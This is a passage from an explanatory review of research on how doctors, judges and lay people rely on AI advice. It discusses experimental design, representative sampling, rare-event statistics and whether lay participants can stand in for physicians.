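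Scores in the middle of the scale also seem to be the least useful. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. This may have protected them from a problem in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where AI predictions near the middle of the scale increased radiologists' errors.

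It also fits a two-stage account that Vodrahalli and colleagues proposed for lay people, in which a person first decides whether to use the advice and then decides how far to move towards it.

Individuals differed widely in both settings, which the averages don't show. Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm, but a few did better. About half of the radiologists in the X-ray experiment did better with AI. Forbidding judges to override the algorithm would have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse.

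In both settings, extra information helps only if people use it well. Patients' clinical histories made radiologists more accurate, and the new allegation probably helped the Colorado teams, but most bail judges used their extra information badly. The Colorado teams may have had an easier task, because the algorithm left out one obviously important fact and they knew what it was. Judges had to find the useful details in a report that also contained many details that seemed useful but were irrelevant.

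### What depends on the institution

How closely experts follow an algorithm also depends on what happens to them if they don't. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may be blamed less if that person commits a crime.

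Elections can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), just before facing re-election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the judges had relied more on the algorithm without using it any better.

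Selective labels may add to this pressure. The public can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but not whether a detained one would have, so a cautious judge has more to fear from release. Doctors face different pressures. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman after a mammogram usually learns from the follow-up tests that she is healthy, while a missed cancer may go undetected for years.

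Hospitals could also change how much doctors rely on AI without changing the doctors' judgement. If hospitals required a second doctor's signature to dismiss an AI warning, as Allegheny required a supervisor's to drop a high-risk case, doctors would probably dismiss fewer warnings and accept some that they were right to doubt.

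## Why study medical decisions with simplified laboratory tasks?

Angelova and colleagues had records of 37,855 real bail decisions, but they had to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released. In a laboratory task, researchers know the right answer to every case because they chose or invented the cases. They also decide when the AI is wrong and who sees its advice. But a simplified task may leave out whatever makes the real decision difficult, so it suits some questions much better than others.

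### What the experimenter controls

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, shows how much researchers can set in advance. Participants judged 12 short patient cases. Three came without AI help, three with information from an AI, and six with information plus two recommendations, one about a blood transfusion and one about neurosurgery. The researchers simulated the AI so that every participant got nine right recommendations and three wrong ones.

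Researchers can rarely make such a clean comparison with a working AI. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, for example, GPT-4's accuracy varied with the format of its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* avoided this problem by using fixed advice. All participants saw the same photographs, details and asking price for each property, and only the box with the AI's assessment differed between groups.

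It is also hard to know whether a medical decision was right. Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may spend a long time in intensive care, and their survival depends on many decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) therefore scores physicians' choices by estimated mortality and an expert panel's ratings, and acknowledges that both are imperfect substitutes for knowing whether the patient would have lived.

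Researchers can use only medical cases that have a clear answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) screened 4,460 cases and dropped any without a single definitive answer. This makes scoring reliable, but it removes the ambiguous cases in which a doctor might most want a second opinion. With a logic puzzle or an invented disease, the answer is certain because the researchers wrote the rule that determines it.

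Participants also have no prior knowledge of an invented disease. The Danish physicians who judged urinary infections already knew the dipstick but not the AI tool, which made it hard to compare the two fairly. If researchers invented both tests and labelled one "AI", neither would be familiar.

Finally, researchers can give participants wrong advice without endangering a patient.

### The arithmetic of rare events

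*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical laboratory session. Participants learn the task from a tutorial, take a short quiz to check their understanding, practise on three cases with feedback, and then make 50 decisions with AI advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each person gets about five wrong suggestions.

Five decisions on wrong advice are too few to show how often an individual accepts it. Someone who accepts wrong advice 40% of the time would accept two of the five on average, but about a third of such people would accept none or one, and nearly a third would accept three or more. Researchers therefore pool many people's decisions. If a new display reduced the acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 30%, they would need about 360 decisions on wrong advice with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five decisions each, that is 72 people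 per display. In practice they would need more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

Now suppose that the 50 cases are mammograms from ordinary screening, and that 0.6% of the women have cancer. The average reader would see 0.3 cancers, and about three in four readers would see none. If the AI is 90% accurate for women with and without cancer, it would still make about five errors per reader, but nearly all of them would be false alarms. An experiment on how readers respond when the AI misses a cancer would need far more people:

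| Share of the 50 cases with cancer | Cancers per reader | Cancers the AI misses per reader | Readers needed per display for 360 decisions on missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 2.5 | 144 |
| 0.6% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 12,000 |

With ordinary screening cases, 144 readers could replace those 12,000 only if each read more than 4,000 mammograms. Taib and colleagues instead put 14 cancers that a commercial tool had missed into a set of 60 mammograms. At the rates in this example, 14 such cases would occur among about 23,000 women.

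Readers may notice the extra cancers and adjust, as the FDA warns, but without them researchers could hardly study missed cancers at all.

A similar problem arises when advice makes little difference to most patients. The sepsis researchers chose complex cases because they expected the advice to have so little effect in simple ones that only an extremely large study could detect it. Their results therefore don't show how the advice would affect simpler decisions.

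### The shortage of doctors

Doctors are scarce and busy, which makes them hard to recruit for experiments. Gaube and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 radiologists and 128 doctors in internal or emergency medicine for their experiment with marks on chest X-rays. They emailed hospitals across the United States and Canada and offered entry to a raffle, but recruited 106 radiologists and 117 of the other doctors.

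Gaube and colleagues had to keep the experiment to 10 or 15 minutes and eight X-rays to recruit even that many doctors. They then excluded two of the eight X-rays, one because it was normal and had nothing to mark and the other because a technical fault had removed its marks. That left six answers per doctor, and they warn that they could have missed small effects. The radiologists' 3.4% improvement, which could have been due to chance, may be one of them. The X-rays were also too easy to leave much room for improvement, since radiologists who saw marked AI advice were right 95% of the time.

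Lay people are much easier to recruit than doctors. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, asked people on an online platform how urgently patients needed care. In two days they collected 3,960 usable judgements from 198 people, compared with 1,332 judgements in the X-ray experiment. They paid each person $1 for ten minutes, plus 2 cents for each right answer.

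Researchers can therefore try several designs on lay people and test only the most promising one on doctors. This works only if the design that helps lay people most is also among the best for doctors.

### From logic puzzles to stored scans

Researchers can choose how far to simplify a task. In one of the more abstract studies, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions about short passages with the help of AI advice. People who overestimated their performance relied on the AI less. A tutorial that corrected their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate and helped them rely on the AI more appropriately. But people who had underestimated themselves did worse after the tutorial, possibly because learning how good they were made them feel superior to the AI.

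Logic problems are well suited to studying overconfidence because they have clear right answers, so there is little doubt about who overestimated their own performance. A radiologist who seems overconfident may just disagree with the panel that decided the correct diagnoses.

Other tasks keep more of what a doctor does:

| Task | Who can do it | Where the right answer comes from | What it keeps of diagnosis |
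|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle | Most adults | The rules of logic | Weighing advice against one's own reasoning |
| Fictional disease | Most adults, after instructions | A rule the researchers invented | Inferring a disease from signs |
| Real images of cells or skin | Lay people, after minutes of training | Laboratory tests or experts | The visual ambiguity of real tissue |
| Written case | Doctors and medical students | A confirmed diagnosis or a panel | Medical knowledge and competing diagnoses |
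| Stored scan | Doctors who read such scans | Follow-up tests or a panel | The specialist's own skill |

Tasks lower in the table are more like clinical work, but fewer people can do them and the right answers are generally less certain.

An experiment can also be realistic in some ways but not others. A stored X-ray is what a radiologist would see at work, but reading it online for a raffle ticket is very different from clinical work. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, object to dismissing experiments for lacking "ecological validity", a term that researchers use in many senses and often don't define. They recommend specifying the situation of interest instead. By that standard, a logic puzzle is a poor way to study how radiologists search an image, but it may be a good way to study overconfidence.

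### Testing a theory or estimating an effect

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments against the complaint that their results don't apply to real life. He pointed out that researchers often don't intend the results to apply to real life. A theory predicts what should happen under certain conditions, and researchers can create those conditions in a laboratory to test the prediction.

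Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys are a famous example of using an artificial situation to test a theory. The theory, as Simply Psychology's *Harry Harlow Monkey Experiments in Psychology* explains, was that infants become attached to whoever feeds them. Harlow separated monkeys from their mothers at birth and gave them two artificial ones, one made of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. The infants clung to the cloth mother even when only the wire one provided milk. Monkeys in the wild never face this choice, but the result still counted against the theory, which predicted that the infants would cling to the mother that fed them.

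Researchers can test theories about AI advice in the same way. For example, the Danish physicians seemed to count evidence twice when the AI had already used a test result that they could see for themselves. To check whether people in general do this, researchers could invent a disease and two tests, tell lay people that the second test only repeats the first, and see whether the second result still changes their estimates. If it doesn't, double counting isn't universal, and the physicians' behaviour may have more to do with their training. A change in the estimates would be consistent with a general tendency to double count, but we still wouldn't know how often doctors make this error or how many patients it harms.

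Those questions are about the size of an effect, so answering them requires realistic cases, real doctors and an AI like the one they would use. Agarwal and colleagues made both kinds of claim in their chest X-ray experiment. They claimed that people treat an AI's evidence as independent of their own, which is a theory researchers can test with simple tasks. They also estimated that this pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, a figure that could change with a different AI or different patients.

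Mook adds that an artificial setting can make a generalisation more convincing. If people accept wrong advice about whether an image contains more dark cells or light ones, even though they could check by looking, they will probably also accept wrong advice when the error is harder to see. But this inference assumes that the real setting offers no extra protection, and doctors' training and concern for their patients may protect them.

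Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, conclude that researchers developing a theory shouldn't try to maximise external validity in any single study. This is reasonable advice for one study, but if every study in a field followed it, researchers would never learn which effects are large enough to matter. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) observes that many designs for clinical AI tend to fall short of their aims outside the laboratory. A hospital choosing software needs to know what usually happens when doctors use it, so an experiment that shows only what can happen isn't enough.

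### Brunswik's demand for representative cases

The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought that his colleagues worried about whether their participants represented a wider population, but not about whether their tasks represented situations outside the laboratory (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004, *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*). He wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sampled people. In 1944, he had an experimenter follow a student through her daily life for four weeks, stopping her at random moments to ask her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 judgements.

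Research on overconfidence shows why it matters how experimenters choose their questions. In a typical experiment, people say which of two cities is larger and how sure they are. Someone who knows that Atlanta has one of the busiest airports might sensibly choose it over Baltimore, because cities with busy airports tend to be larger, but Baltimore had more inhabitants. If the experimenter picks many pairs like this, people who use a good clue will look overconfident.

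Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this in 1991. On selected questions, people were right 52.9% of the time but their average confidence was 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 percentage points. On questions about randomly sampled German cities, they were right 71.7% of the time and their confidence was 70.8%. The random questions were also easier, but a later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern after allowing for difficulty.

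Researchers could create a similar illusion by inventing an AI's errors. Suppose a real AI usually reports low confidence when it is wrong, and doctors have learned to follow it when its confidence is high. If an experimenter makes the AI wrong in randomly chosen cases without lowering its confidence, those doctors will accept a lot of wrong advice. They will look gullible, even though their strategy works well in the clinic.

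Kopka and colleagues applied Brunswik's idea to apps that tell people whether they need medical care. Researchers had often tested these apps on 45 cases written by clinicians, partly from textbooks. Kopka and colleagues instead drew 45 cases from 8,794 posts on an online forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. They matched the mix of symptoms to what people enter into such apps. Two physicians then decided how urgent each case was.

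The new cases changed the results. Drugs.com ranked first of 12 apps on the old cases but seventh on the new ones. Some of the apps may have changed between the two tests, but five language models tested on both sets within two days also scored higher on the new cases (68%, up from 58% on the old ones).

Lay people's overall accuracy was about the same on both sets, but they made different mistakes. They recognised 68% of emergencies in the old cases and 79% in the new ones. For problems that needed only self-care, the figures were 47% and 35%. Both sets of results suggest that people mainly need help recognising when they can safely stay at home, and the evidence is stronger in the new cases.

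The figure for emergencies is much less certain, however, because the language models' published scores imply that only 2 of the 45 new cases were emergencies. The new sample had so few of these cases, where mistakes are most dangerous, because it was more realistic than the old one.

Describing a case in writing may also change how experts judge it. Dhami and colleagues recount an experiment in which seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. The experts seemed to use 9 to 11 features when they read descriptions of 64 invented pigs, but fewer than three when they looked at photographs of 8 real ones. This evidence is weak, because a statistical analysis of only eight pigs can't detect the influence of so many features. Dhami and colleagues also review nine comparisons between representative and artificial cases. Six found differences in how people judged them, and three,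 including one with general practitioners, did not.

Brunswik's method of representative sampling is hard to use when a condition is rare, because a representative set of 50 mammograms would usually contain no cancer. One compromise is to include extra cancers, chosen at random from all the cancers in a screening programme, and to use errors that a working AI made. Researchers can then reweight the results to match the prevalence of cancer in the programme.

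Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, argued for a compromise in which an invented task can represent a real one if it has the same structure, including the number of clues, how well each predicts the answer and how closely they are related. A fictional disease could stand in for a real one if its symptoms were just as unreliable and just as closely related. Researchers must still decide which patients to imitate, because chest pain means something different in an emergency department than in a routine check-up.

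### What researchers do in practice

In 2026, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI. The experiments averaged about 309 participants. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and seven simulated the AI. The tasks included identifying birds and leaves, completing mazes, approving loans and planning trips. Only three experiments involved a medical decision, and in two of those, crowd workers made it.

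Raees and Papangelis judged that 45% of the experiments used tasks that weren't relevant to the participants' expertise. Lay people are suitable participants for a task like judging a hotel review, but it is a problem when researchers have them choose a prescription and apply the results to doctors. About half of the papers acknowledged limitations of this kind.

These figures don't describe medical research as a whole, because Raees and Papangelis searched only one general database and one computing database, and kept only experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. But a companion review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that the field largely overlooks realistic decisions.

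Mook's defence covers only some of this work, because many of the 22 experiments tested remedies such as explanations or cognitive forcing. An artificial task can show that a remedy can work, but whether the remedy is worth using depends on how much it helps the people it is meant for.

### What a good stand-in task needs

Researchers first need to say which clinical decision the task represents, because that determines what they can safely leave out. If doctors making that decision see the AI's output from the start, at least some participants should too. If the doctor and the AI both base their judgement on the same scan, the participant and the simulated AI should also share evidence, because otherwise the task can't show whether people count that evidence twice.

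Participants must also be able to do part of the task without help. If they are only guessing, their best strategy is to copy the AI, and the experiment can't show whether they recognise bad advice. They should be right in some of the cases where the AI is wrong, and researchers can check this in a small trial beforehand. Srinivasan and Thomason selected their school science questions by hand so that the answers weren't obvious but lay people could understand every term. A task can also be too easy, as the radiologists' near-perfect scores on the chest X-rays show.

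The AI's mistakes in a laboratory task should be about as hard to detect as those in the clinic. If they are easier to detect, a remedy that encourages people to check the AI's advice will look more useful in the laboratory than it would be in a hospital.

Participants must also care about errors in the way doctors do. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argues that whether a laboratory result generalises depends on what the task means to participants, not on how realistic it looks. Making a task look clinical won't make crowd workers afraid of missing a cancer, but payment can at least reflect how much worse some errors are than others. Kopka and colleagues paid 2 cents for every right answer, so missing an emergency cost participants no more than recommending a needless appointment. If missing a cancer does as much harm as 20 needless scans, researchers could deduct 20 times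 as much for a miss as for a false alarm.

Even a task that meets all these conditions may fail to predict what doctors do. Testing this requires giving doctors and lay people the same advice under the same conditions and comparing how they respond.

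## Do lay people and students behave like doctors on these tasks?

The best test of whether lay people can stand in for doctors would give both groups the same cases, advice and instructions, but researchers have rarely run one. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the type of participant did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together, but that result compares separate experiments, which also differed in their tasks. A few teams have come closer to a direct comparison by repeating a lay experiment with doctors or testing several groups in one project.

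### False labels on fictional patients

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, asked 99 people on an online platform to imagine that they were doctors with a new drug for a rare disease, both fictional. Participants saw 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to give each one the drug, and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. Half of the patients were labelled as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive.

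The labels were false, because under both labels 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Participants could have discovered this from the outcomes. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

Some participants had a large budget for the drug and others a tight one, although everyone could afford to treat all 60 patients. People with a tight budget gave the drug much less often to patients labelled "barely sensitive" than to those labelled "highly sensitive". People with a large budget treated the two groups about equally often, which gave them good evidence that the labels were wrong, but they still rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients.

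In a second experiment, 170 psychology students did the same task with a useless drug. The recovery rate was 70% with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. With either budget, students gave the drug more often to patients labelled sensitive and rated it more effective for them.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, then ran both experiments with people who said they worked as doctors (105 in the first and 118 in the second). They had more than ten years' experience on average. The researchers now told participants in the instructions that the labels came from an AI system.

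| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | Same for both |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | Same for both |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after seeing 60 outcomes. They also rated a useless drug almost as highly as one that more than tripled the recovery rate.

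Participants' opinions of AI made no detectable difference in the first experiment, where the researchers measured them. This is unusual. In a review by Jackson and colleagues, attitudes towards AI predicted how readily clinicians accepted its advice in 10 of the 11 studies that examined the link.

To compare the physicians with the lay participants, we can divide the average gap between the two labels by how much that gap varied from person to person. The figures below come from the published test statistics. The lay participants were internet users for the working drug and psychology students for the useless one.

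| | Lay, large budget | Lay, tight budget | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: gap in treatment | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Working drug: gap in ratings | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Useless drug: gap in treatment | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Useless drug: gap in ratings | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The labels influenced physicians about as much as they did lay people, so medical training doesn't seem to have protected them much. But the lay and physician experiments were separate, and the researchers describe no budget in the physicians' version, so neither lay group is an exact match for the physicians.

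Only the physicians were told that the labels came from AI, which could have made them more trusting or more suspicious. The Danish physicians who judged urinary infections gave less weight to an AI tool than to a dipstick test. If the physicians here were similarly wary, they might have followed the labels even more closely without the mention of AI.

### Why the labels survived the evidence

In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients recovered under either label, and treated patients are the proper comparison. But physicians gave the drug more often to patients labelled highly sensitive, which made the labels look right. A physician who treated patients at the average rates would have given the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the other 30. About 19 patients in the first group would then have recovered, compared with 14 in the second. Someone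 who compared only these totals would conclude that the AI was right.

That can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients with either label recovered whether or not the physician gave them the drug. Vinas and colleagues attribute the belief in the useless drug to a causal illusion, in which people think one event causes another because they often see the two together. At the average treatment rates, a physician would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients take the drug and recover, but only about 8 of the others. Physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it more highly.

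Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been reasonable to trust the labels. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental. In their normal work, they learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

Sixty patients are also too few to rule out a difference in recovery rates between the two labels. If a physician treats 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and sees the same recovery rate in both groups, the true rates could still differ by as much as 28 percentage points. A physician who still believed in a modest difference wasn't necessarily ignoring the evidence.

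The belief that the useless drug worked is harder to defend. At the average rates, a physician would have treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and the two groups would have recovered equally often. These results make a benefit of more than about 23 points unlikely, but the average ratings were 68 and 47.

Some physicians may have misunderstood the question. If they took it to mean the share of treated patients who recovered, they would have answered 70 in both experiments. This fits their ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients, but not their ratings for the other patients, which were about 20 points lower.

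### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested lay people, medical students and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the project under a new title in August 2026. The 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

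Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs, or reasons written by the language model GPT-4V. The researchers gave GPT-4V another system's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain that diagnosis.

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help. The table shows the change in percentage points for each type of advice.

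| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, which suggests that they persuaded people without helping them judge the advice. Compared with the diagnosis alone, written reasons significantly widened the gap between how well people did with right advice and with wrong advice. The written reasons helped overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If it had been right less than about 58% of the time, and the effects had stayed the same size, they would have done more harm than good.

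Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from written reasons than from a heat map or similar photographs, even if the explanation was poor.

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with suggestions from a list of 445 skin diseases as they typed. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. With an AI that was right about 79% of the time, this rose to about 33%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

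Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted bad advice. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the physicians' low accuracy makes it hard to test. Lay people who saw only a diagnosis lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong. If the physicians were about as accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong as on the rest, their accuracy could have fallen by at most 11.5 points.

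The physicians could also have followed wrong advice without becoming less accurate. If the patient had Lyme disease, a physician who switched from "psoriasis" to the AI's "eczema" was wrong both times. This can't happen when lay people choose between melanoma and a mole, because each photograph has only one wrong answer. If a lay person and the AI were both wrong, they had already given the same answer.

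The physicians also left a lot of good advice unused. With AI, they included the right diagnosis among their three answers about 60% of the time, nearly twice as often as they ranked it first. Many seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without preferring it to their own diagnosis.

Physicians improved least with written reasons, by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had also asked GPT-4V to write for a lay reader in one study and a medical reader in the other, so the two groups saw different kinds of text.

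The contrast between physicians and lay people is clearer in their confidence. When AI advice came with written reasons, physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). Among lay people who got wrong advice, written reasons made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

### Medical students on the physicians' task

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the lay and physician results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were so different. Their claim about expertise therefore depends mainly on comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

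The researchers also counted how many people in each group were "deferential", meaning they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. After statistical adjustment, the share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (uncertainty range 0.4 to 13 points). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a "firewall".

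This measure can count physicians as deferential when they simply don't know the answer. Suppose a physician never looks at the AI's advice and has an 11.5% chance of being right about each photograph. The AI is wrong about two or three of the 12, and this physician would get all of those wrong about three-quarters of the time. The physician would therefore usually count as deferential without having been influenced by the AI.

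People who know more dermatology are more likely to get at least one of those photographs right, whatever they think of the AI. A gap of 6.7 points could therefore arise even if students and physicians treated the advice the same way.

RSR would avoid this problem, but at the physicians' level of accuracy, 100 physicians would produce only about 29 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. An easier set of photographs would have tested much better whether expertise protects doctors from bad advice.

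The same flaw affects another finding in the study. Before they saw the AI's advice, deferential lay people were less accurate than other lay people (65.8% versus 72.5%). Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but less accurate people are more likely to count as deferential, so some of the difference would appear even if they were no easier to mislead.

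Experiments described earlier give mixed support to the idea that experts are harder to persuade. A language model's wrong reasoning misled medical students but not radiologists. However, physicians often gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. Expertise may help people question an argument more than it helps them notice that a real passage doesn't prove the claim it is cited for.

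### Seeing the advice first

In each of Xu's groups, about half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and then answered again with it. The others answered with the advice first, then reconsidered their answers after the researchers hid it. Everyone had two attempts, so neither order had the advantage of an extra one.

Whether the advice came first made little difference to final accuracy. The gap was 0.5 percentage points among lay people and 2 points among physicians, and both could easily be due to chance. The share of deferential participants was higher when the advice came first, by an average of 8.4 points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians who saw written reasons, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. Columbia DBMI presents the physicians' result as a weakness in the protection that expertise gives, which is a stronger claim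 than the evidence justifies.

The earlier results from veterinary radiologists and from lay people identifying everyday images make the effect more likely to be real. The order seems to affect experts and lay people in the same direction.

Agreeing with the AI more often isn't always harmful. Jackson and colleagues found only one study that tested the order of advice, and in that study clinicians did better when the AI's advice came first. This result makes sense if the AI was usually right when the clinicians disagreed with it.

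### Students and pathologists looking at cells

If lay people and doctors make decisions in similar ways, the similarity should also appear when there is no AI. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues tested this in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* (2018) with 37 undergraduates and 19 pathologists, who ranged from first-year trainees to senior staff. Both groups judged whether images of single white blood cells showed normal cells or blast cells, a type associated with acute leukaemia.

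Everyone first had 120 rounds of training and practice. In the practice test, the students were right 73% of the time and the pathologists 90%. Both groups then judged 600 images. In some blocks they had five seconds to answer, and in others they had one. In the remaining blocks, a red dot appeared before half of the images to signal that the next cell was probably a blast. The dot was right 65% of the time, and the participants knew this.

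Trueblood and colleagues analysed the answers with a diffusion decision model, which assumes that a person gathers evidence until they have enough to choose. The model estimates how quickly they gather evidence, how much they need before answering, and whether they lean towards one answer before they start. It can therefore give different estimates for two equally accurate people, such as one who sees the cells clearly but answers hastily and one who sees them less clearly but takes more care.

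The pathologists were much better at telling the cells apart, but under time pressure, both groups settled for less evidence. The red dot also made both groups lean slightly towards "blast" before they saw the cell. The researchers had made the dot unreliable because they thought the pathologists might ignore it, but the model suggests the pathologists didn't.

Trueblood and colleagues conclude that experts remain the best participants for this research, but novices are useful because they are easier to recruit. Their evidence for using novices is stronger for the effect of time pressure than for the effect of the dot. A simpler analysis that ignored response times found no clear effect of the dot on the pathologists, and the less experienced pathologists shifted slightly in the opposite direction. With so few pathologists, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the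 groups.

The students found the cells harder to judge than the pathologists did, so they had more reason to rely on the dot. If they relied on it no more than the pathologists did, they probably relied on it too little.

The task also leaves out a difficult part of a pathologist's work, because the researchers excluded the roughly one quarter of the original 840 images on which three experts disagreed. Students and pathologists might differ more on disputed images.

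### More and less expert clinicians

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, which examined expertise more often than any other factor. The table shows how many studies reported each result.

| Compared with less expert clinicians, experts had | More | No clear difference | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in performance with AI | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Trust in the AI, or belief that it was helpful | 0 | 1 | 4 |
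| Agreement with the AI's advice | 0 | 5 | 5 |

This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and "no clear difference" may mean only that a study was too small to detect one. Still, no study found that experts trusted AI more or agreed with it more often, which suggests that experts defer less on average.

Jackson and colleagues argue that expertise had mixed effects on performance because deferring less to the AI helps experts only if they are good enough compared with it. They found two studies in which experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, including *Do as AI say*, the chest X-ray experiment described earlier.

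These results aren't direct evidence about lay people, because everyone in the review was a health professional with relevant knowledge. A "non-expert" might be a trainee or a doctor from another specialty. How much advice people follow also depends heavily on the task, so we can't assume that lay people would defer even more.

In the experiments described earlier, RAIR differed far more among the groups of doctors than between radiologists and lay people. It was about 30% for lay people judging hotel reviews and 27% for radiologists looking for prostate cancer, but 10% for dermatologists rating skin lesions and 64% for physicians answering dermatology questions.

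### What lay experiments can predict

Experiments with lay people are most useful for predicting the direction of an effect. False labels led both lay people and physicians to misjudge a drug, even though they saw the outcomes. Time pressure made both students and pathologists less cautious. In cases like these, researchers can reasonably use lay people to find out whether a problem exists, and then check the result with a smaller group of doctors.

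Researchers can't use lay people to estimate how often doctors will follow wrong advice. The range for right advice, from 10% to 64%, suggests that even one group of doctors may be a poor guide to another.

Lay people may also be poor substitutes for doctors in tests of written explanations. In the skin experiments, the average improvement with each type of advice ranked in opposite orders for the two groups:

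| | Lay people | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +17.7 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +25.8 |

The differences within each column could be due to chance, and the two groups did different tasks. But a software company that tested all four designs on lay people and chose the one that performed best would have picked the design that helped physicians least.

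## What do laboratory tasks leave out, and does it matter?

Experiments differ from normal work even when the participants are doctors. Disease is usually far more common than in practice, no patient can sue, earlier scans may be missing, and no colleague checks the result. Doctors may also have more time than usual, which matters because pathology experts gave an AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried. An omission undermines a result only if it changes how people use advice, and the evidence for such an effect is stronger for some of these omissions than for others.

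### Rare disease

In the earlier screening example, where sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, the software's flags were right 90% of the time when half of the X-rays showed cancer, but only 8% of the time when one in a hundred did. Suppose a doctor accepts every right flag and 40% of the wrong ones. This doctor would accept 47 of the 50 flags in the first group (94%) and about 49 of the 108 in the second (45%). The doctor is equally likely to accept a wrong flag in both groups, and always accepts a right one, but an experimenter who used the 94% figure to predict how often doctors accept flags in clinics would greatly overestimate it.

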